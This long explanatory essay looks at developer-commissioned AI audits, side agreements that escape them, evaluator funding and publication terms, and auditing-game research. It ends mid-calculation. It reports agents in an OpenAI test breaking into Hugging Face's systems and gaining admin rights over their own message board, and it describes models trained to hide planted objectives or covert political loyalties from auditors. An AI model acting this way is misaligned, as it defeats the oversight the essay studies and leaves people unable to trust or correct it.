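# Developer-commissioned AI audits and the side agreements auditors do not see

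## What an AI audit covers and how a side agreement can escape it

In an AI audit, an outside party checks an AI developer's claims about its systems and practices against evidence. The developers here are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and sell access to them. An audit is developer-commissioned when the developer chooses the auditor, and the developer usually pays the auditor too.

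Developers also make deals with other parties. A ministry may want a chatbot that follows the national school curriculum, or an intelligence agency may want a model that will discuss secret documents. A negotiated change is a change a developer makes to a product or model because an outside party, called the counterparty, asked or paid for it. A side agreement is a written or oral arrangement between the audited company and a counterparty, and it does not appear in the records the auditor receives.

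Accountants have long dealt with side agreements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, has a standard on confirmation, in which an auditor directly asks a counterparty to state the terms of its dealings with the audited company. That standard, *AS 2310* (2023), lists "undisclosed written or oral side agreements" among the terms an auditor should consider confirming when a complex or unusual transaction carries a significant risk of misstatement. A side agreement need not involve bad intent. A manager may have hidden the document, but it's also possible that the auditor never asked for it.

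### Audits and model evaluations

Audits and evaluations can produce quite different evidence, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or the organisations behind them, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. In a model evaluation, the most common kind, the evaluator tests the model's behaviour by giving it questions or tasks and scoring the results. An audit may include such tests, but it also covers the company's records, activities and claims.

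The same paper gives two sample conclusions that need different kinds of evidence. In one, an auditor with three weeks of access finds no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, a conclusion that testing can support. In the other, an auditor confirms that the company followed its own release procedure. That requires documents and probably interviews, because questioning a chatbot can't establish who approved its release. Similarly, a test may show that a model favours a product, but an auditor would need other evidence to establish that the change was negotiated.

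An audit's scope, meaning the systems, periods, records and questions it covers, also limits what the auditor can conclude. An audit of a developer's main public chatbot in March does not support conclusions about a version the developer built for one customer in April.

Audits also vary in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, tests several versions of it, and takes the company's statements largely at face value. They very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000, and they list "any intentional concealment" among the things such an audit cannot detect. The second level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor reads decision records, interviews staff and checks that the model under test matches the one in public use, but could still miss a long-running effort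 to conceal something. They expect an audit to catch most concealment only at the third level, where the auditor may examine any part of the company. They thought that level might become feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon. They designed the fourth level to detect active deception, but judged it infeasible at the time of writing.

When they surveyed auditing in December 2025, most practice fell below even the first of these levels. They concluded that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist, although they counted a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a non-profit evaluator, among the first audits at the lowest level. A developer that wanted to keep a side agreement from its auditor would therefore face, at most, the kind of audit least suited to finding it.

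### Where a negotiated change can sit

In a hypothetical case, a hotel chain pays a developer to make the developer's chatbot name the chain's hotels first when users in Germany ask where to stay. The developer could do this in at least four ways, and each leaves different traces.

The easiest method is to hide an instruction in the system prompt, a block of text that developers commonly place ahead of a user's conversation and that the user normally does not see. One added sentence about hotels might be enough. The developer could insert it on a Friday and delete it on Monday. The traces are the text itself, the file's edit history, if the developer keeps one, and any logs that preserve the full input to the model.

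A separately trained version takes more work. The developer fine-tunes an existing model, training it further on examples that favour the chain. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The preference is spread across those numbers, so nobody can find it by reading a sentence. But this method leaves the most records of the four: a set of training examples, a log of the training run, a record of the computing time, a stored copy of the new weights and probably some test results.

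Filters are programs outside the model that inspect what a user sends or what the model returns, and block or alter some of it. A filter could remove rival hotels from the model's answer. A developer could also loosen a filter for a customer who finds the ordinary one too strict. An auditor would look for the filter's settings, the list of accounts exempt from it, and the log of what it blocked.

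A model version here means a particular combination of weights, instructions, filters and settings. Using routing, the software that decides which version answers each request, the developer can leave its main version untouched and send only German users to the altered one. An auditor testing from an account in London would then get the ordinary chatbot and could truthfully report that it favours no one. Routing rules and server logs would show that German users get a different version, provided the logs record which version gave each answer.

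Brundage and colleagues treat these as general hazards of auditing, whether or not anyone has paid for the change. They use "portfolio blindness" to describe an audit that examines a flagship product but misses the "fine-tunes for specific customers". "Configuration drift" refers to changes to prompts, filters or routing that make an audit's findings out of date, including routing changes that affect only some users or certain times of day.

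The traces described so far are all technical. They can show that the chatbot favours the chain, but not that the chain paid for it. An engineer might have added the same sentence after a user survey. Proof that the change was negotiated has to come from commercial records such as the contract, the invoice, or emails between the sales staff and the engineers. An auditor needs both technical and commercial evidence, and a way to connect them. If the deal was an oral promise, the commercial evidence may consist of people's memories.

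### Customisation in the open

Developers sometimes change their products for outside parties, and they announce some of these changes themselves. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced custom models for US national security agencies. According to its announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the company built them on feedback from government customers, and they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Nextgov/FCW, in *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), cited an unnamed source as saying the models could operate in top-secret environments. Anthropic disclosed the type of customer and the direction of the change, and said the models had gone through its usual safety testing. The announcement did not include contract terms or a figure for how far refusals had fallen.

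A contract can change what a customer may do with a model without changing the model. Anthropic explains in *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) that its contracts with government customers may tailor the restrictions on use, for instance to let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence. An auditor who found such a contract would learn what the customer is permitted to do, but would still have to ask how the model behaves.

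Side agreements matter slightly more for country-specific versions of ChatGPT, because the counterparty may care what the chatbot tells people. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. Under the limits it sets, localisation may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires an omission, OpenAI will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI made these promises for products that it offers directly to consumers.

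On the same day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was designing a version for the United Arab Emirates' government, which OpenAI officials confirmed to him. One unnamed person who had worked on the project told him that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That claim rests on a single source, and the parties were still settling the details. If the report is right, a version for government use might fall outside the consumer promises, and an auditor would need to see the agreement to find out what replaced them. OpenAI's broader prohibitions, on uses such as mass surveillance and manipulation, apply to every deployment.

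In the case of advertising, by contrast, the developer denies that the answers change at all. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had extended them to several other countries by August. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as labelled, visually separate from the answer and without influence on it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more specific in a post that The Hans India quoted in *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*, saying that the company "will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". An audit could verify this claim, but the auditor would have to read the advertising contracts as well as test the answers, since the claim is about what OpenAI accepts money for.

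Developers sometimes publish part of a contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes several clauses from its deal to supply models to the US military for classified work, and says that OpenAI keeps full control over its safety measures. OpenAI published the post on February 28, and by March 2 the parties had added language on domestic surveillance. An auditor who collected the terms on February 28 would have had an outdated agreement two days later, even though no one had hidden anything.

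None of these arrangements is improper merely because it alters a product. Teaching a school chatbot the Estonian curriculum, for example, probably improves it. Confidential terms are also ordinary, because prices are commercially sensitive and a contract for classified work may contain details that neither side can legally publish. A company can keep a contract from the public and still show it to the auditor. It is concealing an agreement when it withholds one that the auditor has asked for, or one that it knows is relevant to the claims under audit.

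### Four conditions for a report

An auditor will report a negotiated change only if four conditions hold: the change is in scope, evidence of it reaches the auditor, the auditor has both a reason and an incentive to pursue that evidence, and the terms of the engagement allow the auditor to report the result. Even if each condition is fairly likely to hold, more than half of such changes could go unreported. With a hypothetical 80% chance for each condition, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of a report would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

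An audit with a narrow scope may not meet the first condition. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments focus on technical systems, often on the model alone, and give comparatively little attention to how the company runs itself. In the hotel case, an auditor hired to test the public chatbot for dangerous capabilities could do the job perfectly without encountering the deal, because the test would leave out the sales contract and quite possibly the German version too.

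Restricted access threatens the second. Most evaluators have only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs but not inspect weights, training data or internal records. They see the behaviour of whichever version the developer serves them. A confidentiality clause between the developer and the hotel chain can have a similar effect, because it gives the developer a reason, perhaps a sincere one, to withhold the contract.

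Payment by the audited company affects the third condition. An auditor who hopes for another engagement has some incentive not to follow up on an awkward invoice, even if the current fee does not depend on the findings. Evaluators also rely on the developer's goodwill for access to future models. The auditor also needs a reason to look. US financial auditors start by presuming a fraud risk in how a company books its revenue, and the PCAOB notes that they may respond by asking customers to confirm that no side agreements exist. AI auditors do not yet have generally accepted criteria, let alone such a presumption.

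The fourth condition depends on the auditor's contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues write that these contracts are almost always confidential and individually negotiated, and that outsiders rarely see the publication rights in them. If the contract lets the developer veto publication, the auditor may know about the hotel deal and be unable to mention it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that reports list what the audit excluded and why, and that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. Readers would then at least know where the auditor could not look, though an auditor cannot list an agreement as an exclusion without knowing it exists.

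It is not known whether a side agreement has ever misled an AI auditor. The dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI funded, concerned an evaluator's own contract with the developer rather than a hidden change to a model. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that it has happened, and a 5% chance that the public would have heard about it if it had. Hearing nothing should lower the 20% only to about 19%. If the chance of hearing about it were 80%, hearing nothing would lower the 20% to about 5%. The low chance of hearing about it seems closer to the present situation, because there are few audits, contracts are confidential, and audit methods cannot detect deliberate concealment. The lack of reports is not grounds for suspicion either, since a young industry with few audits and no side agreements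 would also produce none.

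## What AI evaluators are shown, paid and allowed to say

In the FrontierMath dispute, the evaluator, Epoch AI, knew the terms of its contract with the developer, but the public did not. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark, a set of problems that researchers use to compare models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems and agreed to keep them confidential, because a developer with the answers could train a model to repeat them.

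According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and paid for the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the benchmark launched in November and received it before OpenAI announced its new model o3 on December 20.

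OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The funding became public the same day, when Epoch added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions until January 2025, after a post on the online forum LessWrong had criticised the arrangement.

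Many of the mathematicians had not known either, partly because Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming OpenAI. By its own account, Epoch could still have told them that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but it did not do so systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that it should also have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership.

OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, according to The Decoder. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, though Epoch would still have needed a way to check that OpenAI was keeping it.

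### What the held-out problems could protect

Epoch's check for memorisation was a set of 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the statements of these problems but not the solutions. A model that had memorised answers to the other 250 should do noticeably worse on these 50.

The test is sound but fairly weak with so few problems. Suppose the two sets are equally hard and a model that has memorised no answers can solve a quarter of such problems. Its scores on the two sets will still differ by chance, often by 5 points or more. A statistician would ordinarily need a gap of about 13 points to treat it as evidence of memorisation. A model that had memorised a few dozen answers could show a smaller gap.

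OpenAI would also have the statements of the 50 held-out problems, so it could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them. The held-out set also could not reveal a subtler advantage, which is that a developer with 250 hard problems and their solutions can test each experimental model on them and keep the ones that do best. The resulting model may be better at mathematics and so do well on the held-out problems too, but OpenAI's competitors didn't have the same problems to practise on.

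The set was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test. Neither Epoch nor The Decoder reported any evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

Epoch has since changed its policy and promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It can still test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. However, it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, so another institute can't repeat the tests unless OpenAI agrees.

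Epoch needed different terms on what it could publish. Better access would not have helped, because Epoch had read the contract, unlike the auditor in the hotel example.

### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the companies they evaluate. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, says on its featured research page that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, which include company reviews and tests of new models. It also says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its money comes mostly from foundations and individual donors, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Few evaluators could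 count on that much from donors, so METR's policy may be hard for others to copy.

METR does accept free tokens, the units of text developers use to measure model usage. In one investigation last summer, it used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. METR can't pay salaries with these credits, and they probably cost OpenAI less than the list price. But METR needs them for much of its work, and a developer can stop providing them.

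By contrast, Apollo Research, which tests models for behaviour such as deception, generally asks the parties it works for to pay market rates until the field develops better mechanisms, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which argues that evaluators deserve fair pay. To limit the conflict of interest, Apollo does not let its pay depend on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. These rules remove the cruder incentives, but Apollo still has an incentive to please clients who might hire it again.

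The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with a public budget, so it does not need fees from developers. It tests some models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that its tests and those of its American counterpart have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Some developers have given government institutes more than black-box access, including internal documents and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). But participation was voluntary when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field, so the institute still needed developers' cooperation.

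Commercial firms also do some of this work. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate key findings of an internal investigation, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anthropic has taken on the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture would easily pass a test of financial independence from one client, but it might still hope to sell that client other services, which is a weaker version of the same problem.

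### Who controls the text

An evaluator that takes no fee may still let the company influence what it publishes. METR has been unusually candid about this. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents working inside those companies could start operating without permission. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal model and a wide range of non-public information. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering all four.

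The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit some reports for approval. But the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could include, and METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR gave the companies notice by sending them a draft a week before publication, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

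Companies could also leave silently at any point before they had approved non-public information for the report. If a fifth company had joined and then left after METR asked about an awkward contract, the published report would look the same. There's no evidence that this happened, but readers can't learn much from four companies finishing unless they know how many started.

METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had affected its judgement. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but it is worrying that METR had a reason to apply a stricter standard to claims companies would dislike. METR still stood by its conclusions.

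These constraints have not prevented METR from publishing criticism. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR reviewed that argument using non-public materials and concluded, in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is decent evidence that METR will publish an unwelcome finding on a question the company has asked it to examine, but weaker evidence about what would happen if METR came across something the company had not meant to show it.

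An earlier review shows how an evaluator can help readers judge what a company has removed. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and METR's review discussed the redactions in the public version, so readers got an opinion from someone who had read the missing passages.

METR's staff are more restricted in conversation. The policy METR (2026) described in February sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, covering unreleased models, METR's funding and its relationships with developers. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on developers. METR even warns them against confirming that they lack access to something, because a denial can reveal information. This is a sensible defence against leaks, but it means that a journalist who asks whether METR has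 seen a developer's customer contracts may not get an answer, even if the answer is no. METR describes its access in its formal reviews, which often include an appendix on the process.

Within METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". If one team learned something about a developer's deal with a customer, another team evaluating the same developer might not hear about it.

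Apollo Research says it redacts sensitive information from its publications and will not accept work that would misrepresent its results. Its published norms don't cover whether a client may review or veto a report.

### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how these terms work in practice. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in detail.

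OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, six of them similar to questions METR had already published for such cases. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The two sides agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. METR took no payment apart from the roughly $400,000 in credits.

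The reviewers originally had two days on OpenAI's premises. They started with about 285 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents had done and thought. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. After the reviewers questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more days. When their second draft still listed gaps, OpenAI invited them back again and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had selected these with a simpler search, for any agent in the test that had used the agents' main message board. The reviewers also received the messages themselves and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

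The outside investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data and wait for OpenAI to provide it. Shortly before the investigation, METR had published a proposal for broader access. According to The Decoder's summary, it would let outside investigators run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents.

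OpenAI allowed the reviewers to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The reviewers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

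To check whether the transcripts were complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. An auditor could check commercial records in a similar way, for example by picking payments at random and asking for the contract behind each.

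Random checks are much better at showing whether a set of records is broadly complete than at finding one missing item. If a company has 1,000 customer payments and one of them comes from a secret deal, an auditor who picks 100 at random will miss it 90% of the time. The auditor would do better to look for unusual payments or ask customers directly.

The reviewers relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed no sign otherwise. They also could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR said it had not noticed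 any specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out.

METR said that OpenAI had been forthcoming, and the repeated invitations support that. It also said that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it was aware that a harsh process might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. Under these terms, the reviewers learned a great deal about the seven questions they had agreed to answer. But they depended on OpenAI for nearly all the evidence, and their questions would not have covered a commercial agreement behind the model or the test.

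### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI promised something similar. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord in which signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic acted on its pledge fairly quickly, announcing on October 15 that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share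 information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

Working in the company's building for months is a substantial improvement on spending six days with data the company has selected. Someone who is there that long can follow up on an odd remark or ask an engineer why a certain version of a model exists. An investigator with a fixed list of questions has much less chance to do that.

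The publication terms are also better. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can ask it to remove information only of certain kinds, including customer data, legally privileged material, and some details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

The exception for customer data would be hard to object to if it covered only users' conversations. But it might also cover a contract with a customer, or the fact that a particular customer had asked for a change. In the hotel case, METR might be free to report that the developer had altered a model for commercial reasons, but not who had paid for it. METR could say that it had removed something about a customer, which would at least alert readers. It might never see the contract, though, because a risk assessment team may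 have no reason to open the sales department's files.

Most of Anthropic's evaluators have less freedom than METR, which was the only one at the highest of three levels when Anthropic announced the arrangement. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can also publish without approval. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Readers told that "independent evaluators" have examined a model would need to know which level those evaluators were on.

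Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Both involve daily access, but a bank can't remove its regulator's inspectors, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. That would remain the case unless a law required the access.

The outcome of OpenAI's promise is less clear. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested the systems that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. METR did not present the exercise as the start of a permanent presence at OpenAI, and it had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, before the September pledges.

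### Whether an auditor would see the contracts

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, each with a list of what the auditor should have access to. An auditor at a higher level also gets everything listed for the levels below.

| Level | Access to models and technical records | Access to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Inputs and outputs of several versions, including chains of thought; the option to switch off safety filters | Written representations; organisation chart; list of key staff; attestations about training |
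| 2: moderate | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of how the company used its computing power | Safety documents; decision records; past incidents; parts of the training data; interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff |
| 3: high | Full access to all models, including their weights; detailed logs and computing records | Authority to examine any area of concern |
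| 4: very high | Continuous verification, designed to detect active deception | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance |

The items listed for the first two levels do not include commercial contracts. An auditor at the second level might still learn of a negotiated change indirectly. A version trained for one customer should appear in the computing records, and the auditor could ask what the run was for. Product staff might also mention it in an interview. But a sentence added to a system prompt would not appear in the records of training runs, and sales staff would be the most likely to know who had paid for it.

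At the third level, the auditor could examine any area of concern, presumably including contracts, but only after something had raised a concern. Brundage and colleagues make this somewhat more likely by asking auditors to consider a company's whole range of models, including any whose weights the developer has sent to a customer's own data centre. An auditor with a complete list of such versions could ask why each one exists and who requested it.

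The written management representations at the first level, which are statements by a company's managers to its auditor, are an easier option. An AI auditor could ask managers to state that they have disclosed every agreement to change how a model behaves. The statement would take a page or two and reveal no technical secrets. It would not stop a manager who was willing to lie, but managers could no longer excuse an omission by saying that nobody had asked.

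Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard terms. Such rules would have directly addressed the FrontierMath case, but they would do less about a deal between the developer and a hotel chain.

### The case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to restrict what outsiders see. Anthropic said in its October announcement that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Every evaluator with deep access also gives attackers another target. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

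In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier that year and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information. A smaller evaluator with less security might have fared worse, or might not have noticed the attack.

Evaluators also have a practical reason to accept limits on what they see. When evaluations are voluntary, a company that dislikes the terms can decline, so an evaluator that insists on full access may not get any. METR let companies withdraw quietly, partly because it needed good working relationships with them. Four large developers took part, and METR said they had given it more direct access to non-public information than in earlier outside evaluations.

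Evidence from the past year suggests that deeper access changes what evaluators find. At OpenAI, METR first received a selection of fewer than 300 transcripts, and it says it significantly expanded and revised its report after receiving more. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report also drew on nonpublic materials. An evaluator who could only ask a chatbot questions could not have done either piece of work.

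Many of the security concerns are about who can take information away, and these can be managed. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using an AI system to analyse or summarise records that the company can't share directly. The investigation at OpenAI shows a weakness in that idea, since an auditor would need to trust the AI system, which the company under audit may have built.

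The case for secrecy is much stronger for weights than for contracts. A thief could use stolen weights to run the model, while a stolen contract might reveal a price or embarrass a customer. An auditor could read a contract in the developer's office without taking a copy, and financial auditors routinely read confidential contracts. Contracts for classified work are harder, because the auditor would need a security clearance. Security doesn't seem a good reason to keep most other agreements from an auditor. Today's evaluations more likely leave them out because evaluators have mainly been asking whether models are dangerous, and have had little reason to ask who paid to change them.

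## Whether testing alone can reveal a negotiated change

An auditor who never sees the hotel contract might still find its effects by testing the chatbot. Researchers study a similar problem with auditing games, in which one group plants an unusual behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first group knows what it planted, it can measure how often the auditors succeed. Nobody can yet measure this for real side agreements.

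### The hidden-objectives experiment

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these games and published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim when asked about it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers invented about 52 of these biases, including one toward recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish.

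Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth had only black-box access, meaning it could only send the model prompts through an API, and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that audits like these take teams of people a few days.

The result suggests that access matters, but four teams are a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the black-box team a quarter of the time. The three successful teams all had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which of the two they needed.

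Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on an early idea, so the researchers also ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. A search tool for the training data and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, were key to finding the objective. In one run, an agent used interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by asking questions. This behavior looks a lot like product placement, and an auditor with only a chat window would have had to think of asking about water.

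The model had a weakness that an auditor could exploit without access to its weights. The researchers had trained it to hide the objective when it answered as the assistant, but not when it wrote the user's side of the conversation. When they made it write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed everything. But this requires control over how the conversation is formatted, which an ordinary chat window does not offer.

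### Success rates by type of access

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours and was trained not to admit it. Some behaviours resemble things an outside party might pay for. For example, some models subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

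An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and write the model's system prompt. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Access | What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Nothing | 35.5% |
| Black-box | Transcripts from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
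| Black-box | A helper that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Black-box | A helper that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Black-box | A helper that supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| White-box (the model's internals) | A tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. On the models easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most effectively against admissions, they lowered it by 3 or 4 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored a useful tool or used it to follow false leads. None of the tools searched the training data, which may partly explain why white-box access looks less valuable here than it did for the human teams.

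The 58% also somewhat overstates how well testing would detect a negotiated change. Much of it comes from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the same helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on some of these models. A developer with a hotel deal would more likely train its model on sample conversations in which the chatbot recommends the hotels. For models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against admissions, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an auditor who brought a developer ten accusations, nine of them wrong, would soon lose credibility.

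In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied the planted behaviour closest to a side agreement. They trained models to favour one politician covertly in narrow circumstances. A fixed set of black-box tests never exposed this unless the tester knew the politician's name, and even then succeeded at most 17% of the time. Telling the tester when the behaviour would appear, but not whom it favoured, did not help. So a list of a developer's customers could be valuable to an auditor even without the contracts, because it would supply names to test.

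Lamerton and Roger had more success checking the training data, where an AI monitor picked out some of the planted examples. But those examples stood out because they encouraged serious harm, and a few thousand conversations recommending a decent hotel in Munich would not stand out.

### How planted behaviours differ from paid ones

In one respect, these games are harder than finding a commercial deal would be, because the researchers trained most of their models to hide what the researchers had planted. A developer that adds a sentence about hotels to a system prompt might not train the chatbot to hide it, and a curious user might get the chatbot to repeat the sentence.

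The games are easier in other respects. The auditors usually know there is something to find. Marks and colleagues' model had about 52 biases, and any of them could have given a team its first clue, while the hotel deal would produce one bias in one country. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces that may make it easier to audit than a model whose behaviour arose more diffusely. Anthropic likewise warns that planted behaviours may not represent those in real models.

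The success rates probably overstate an auditor's chance of finding a commercial deal. A real auditor would not be told that the model has a hidden behaviour, and would have other questions to answer in the same few weeks.

### How many prompts an auditor would need

Suppose a change shows up on a share *p* of prompts. One random prompt misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random prompts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the change at least once, the auditor needs this to fall to 5%:

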